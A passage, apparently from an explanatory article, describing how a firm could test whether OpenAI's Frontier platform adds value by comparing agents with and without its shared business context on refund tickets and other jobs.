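This would show whether the agent is worth having, but not whether Frontier is. To test Frontier, the firm would need to give a third group of tickets to an agent with the same model, tools and permissions but without Frontier's shared business context. The difference between the two agents' results would show what the shared context adds on refunds. The firm would have to repeat the comparison on other jobs, because OpenAI's case for the platform depends on the benefits of many agents using the same information.
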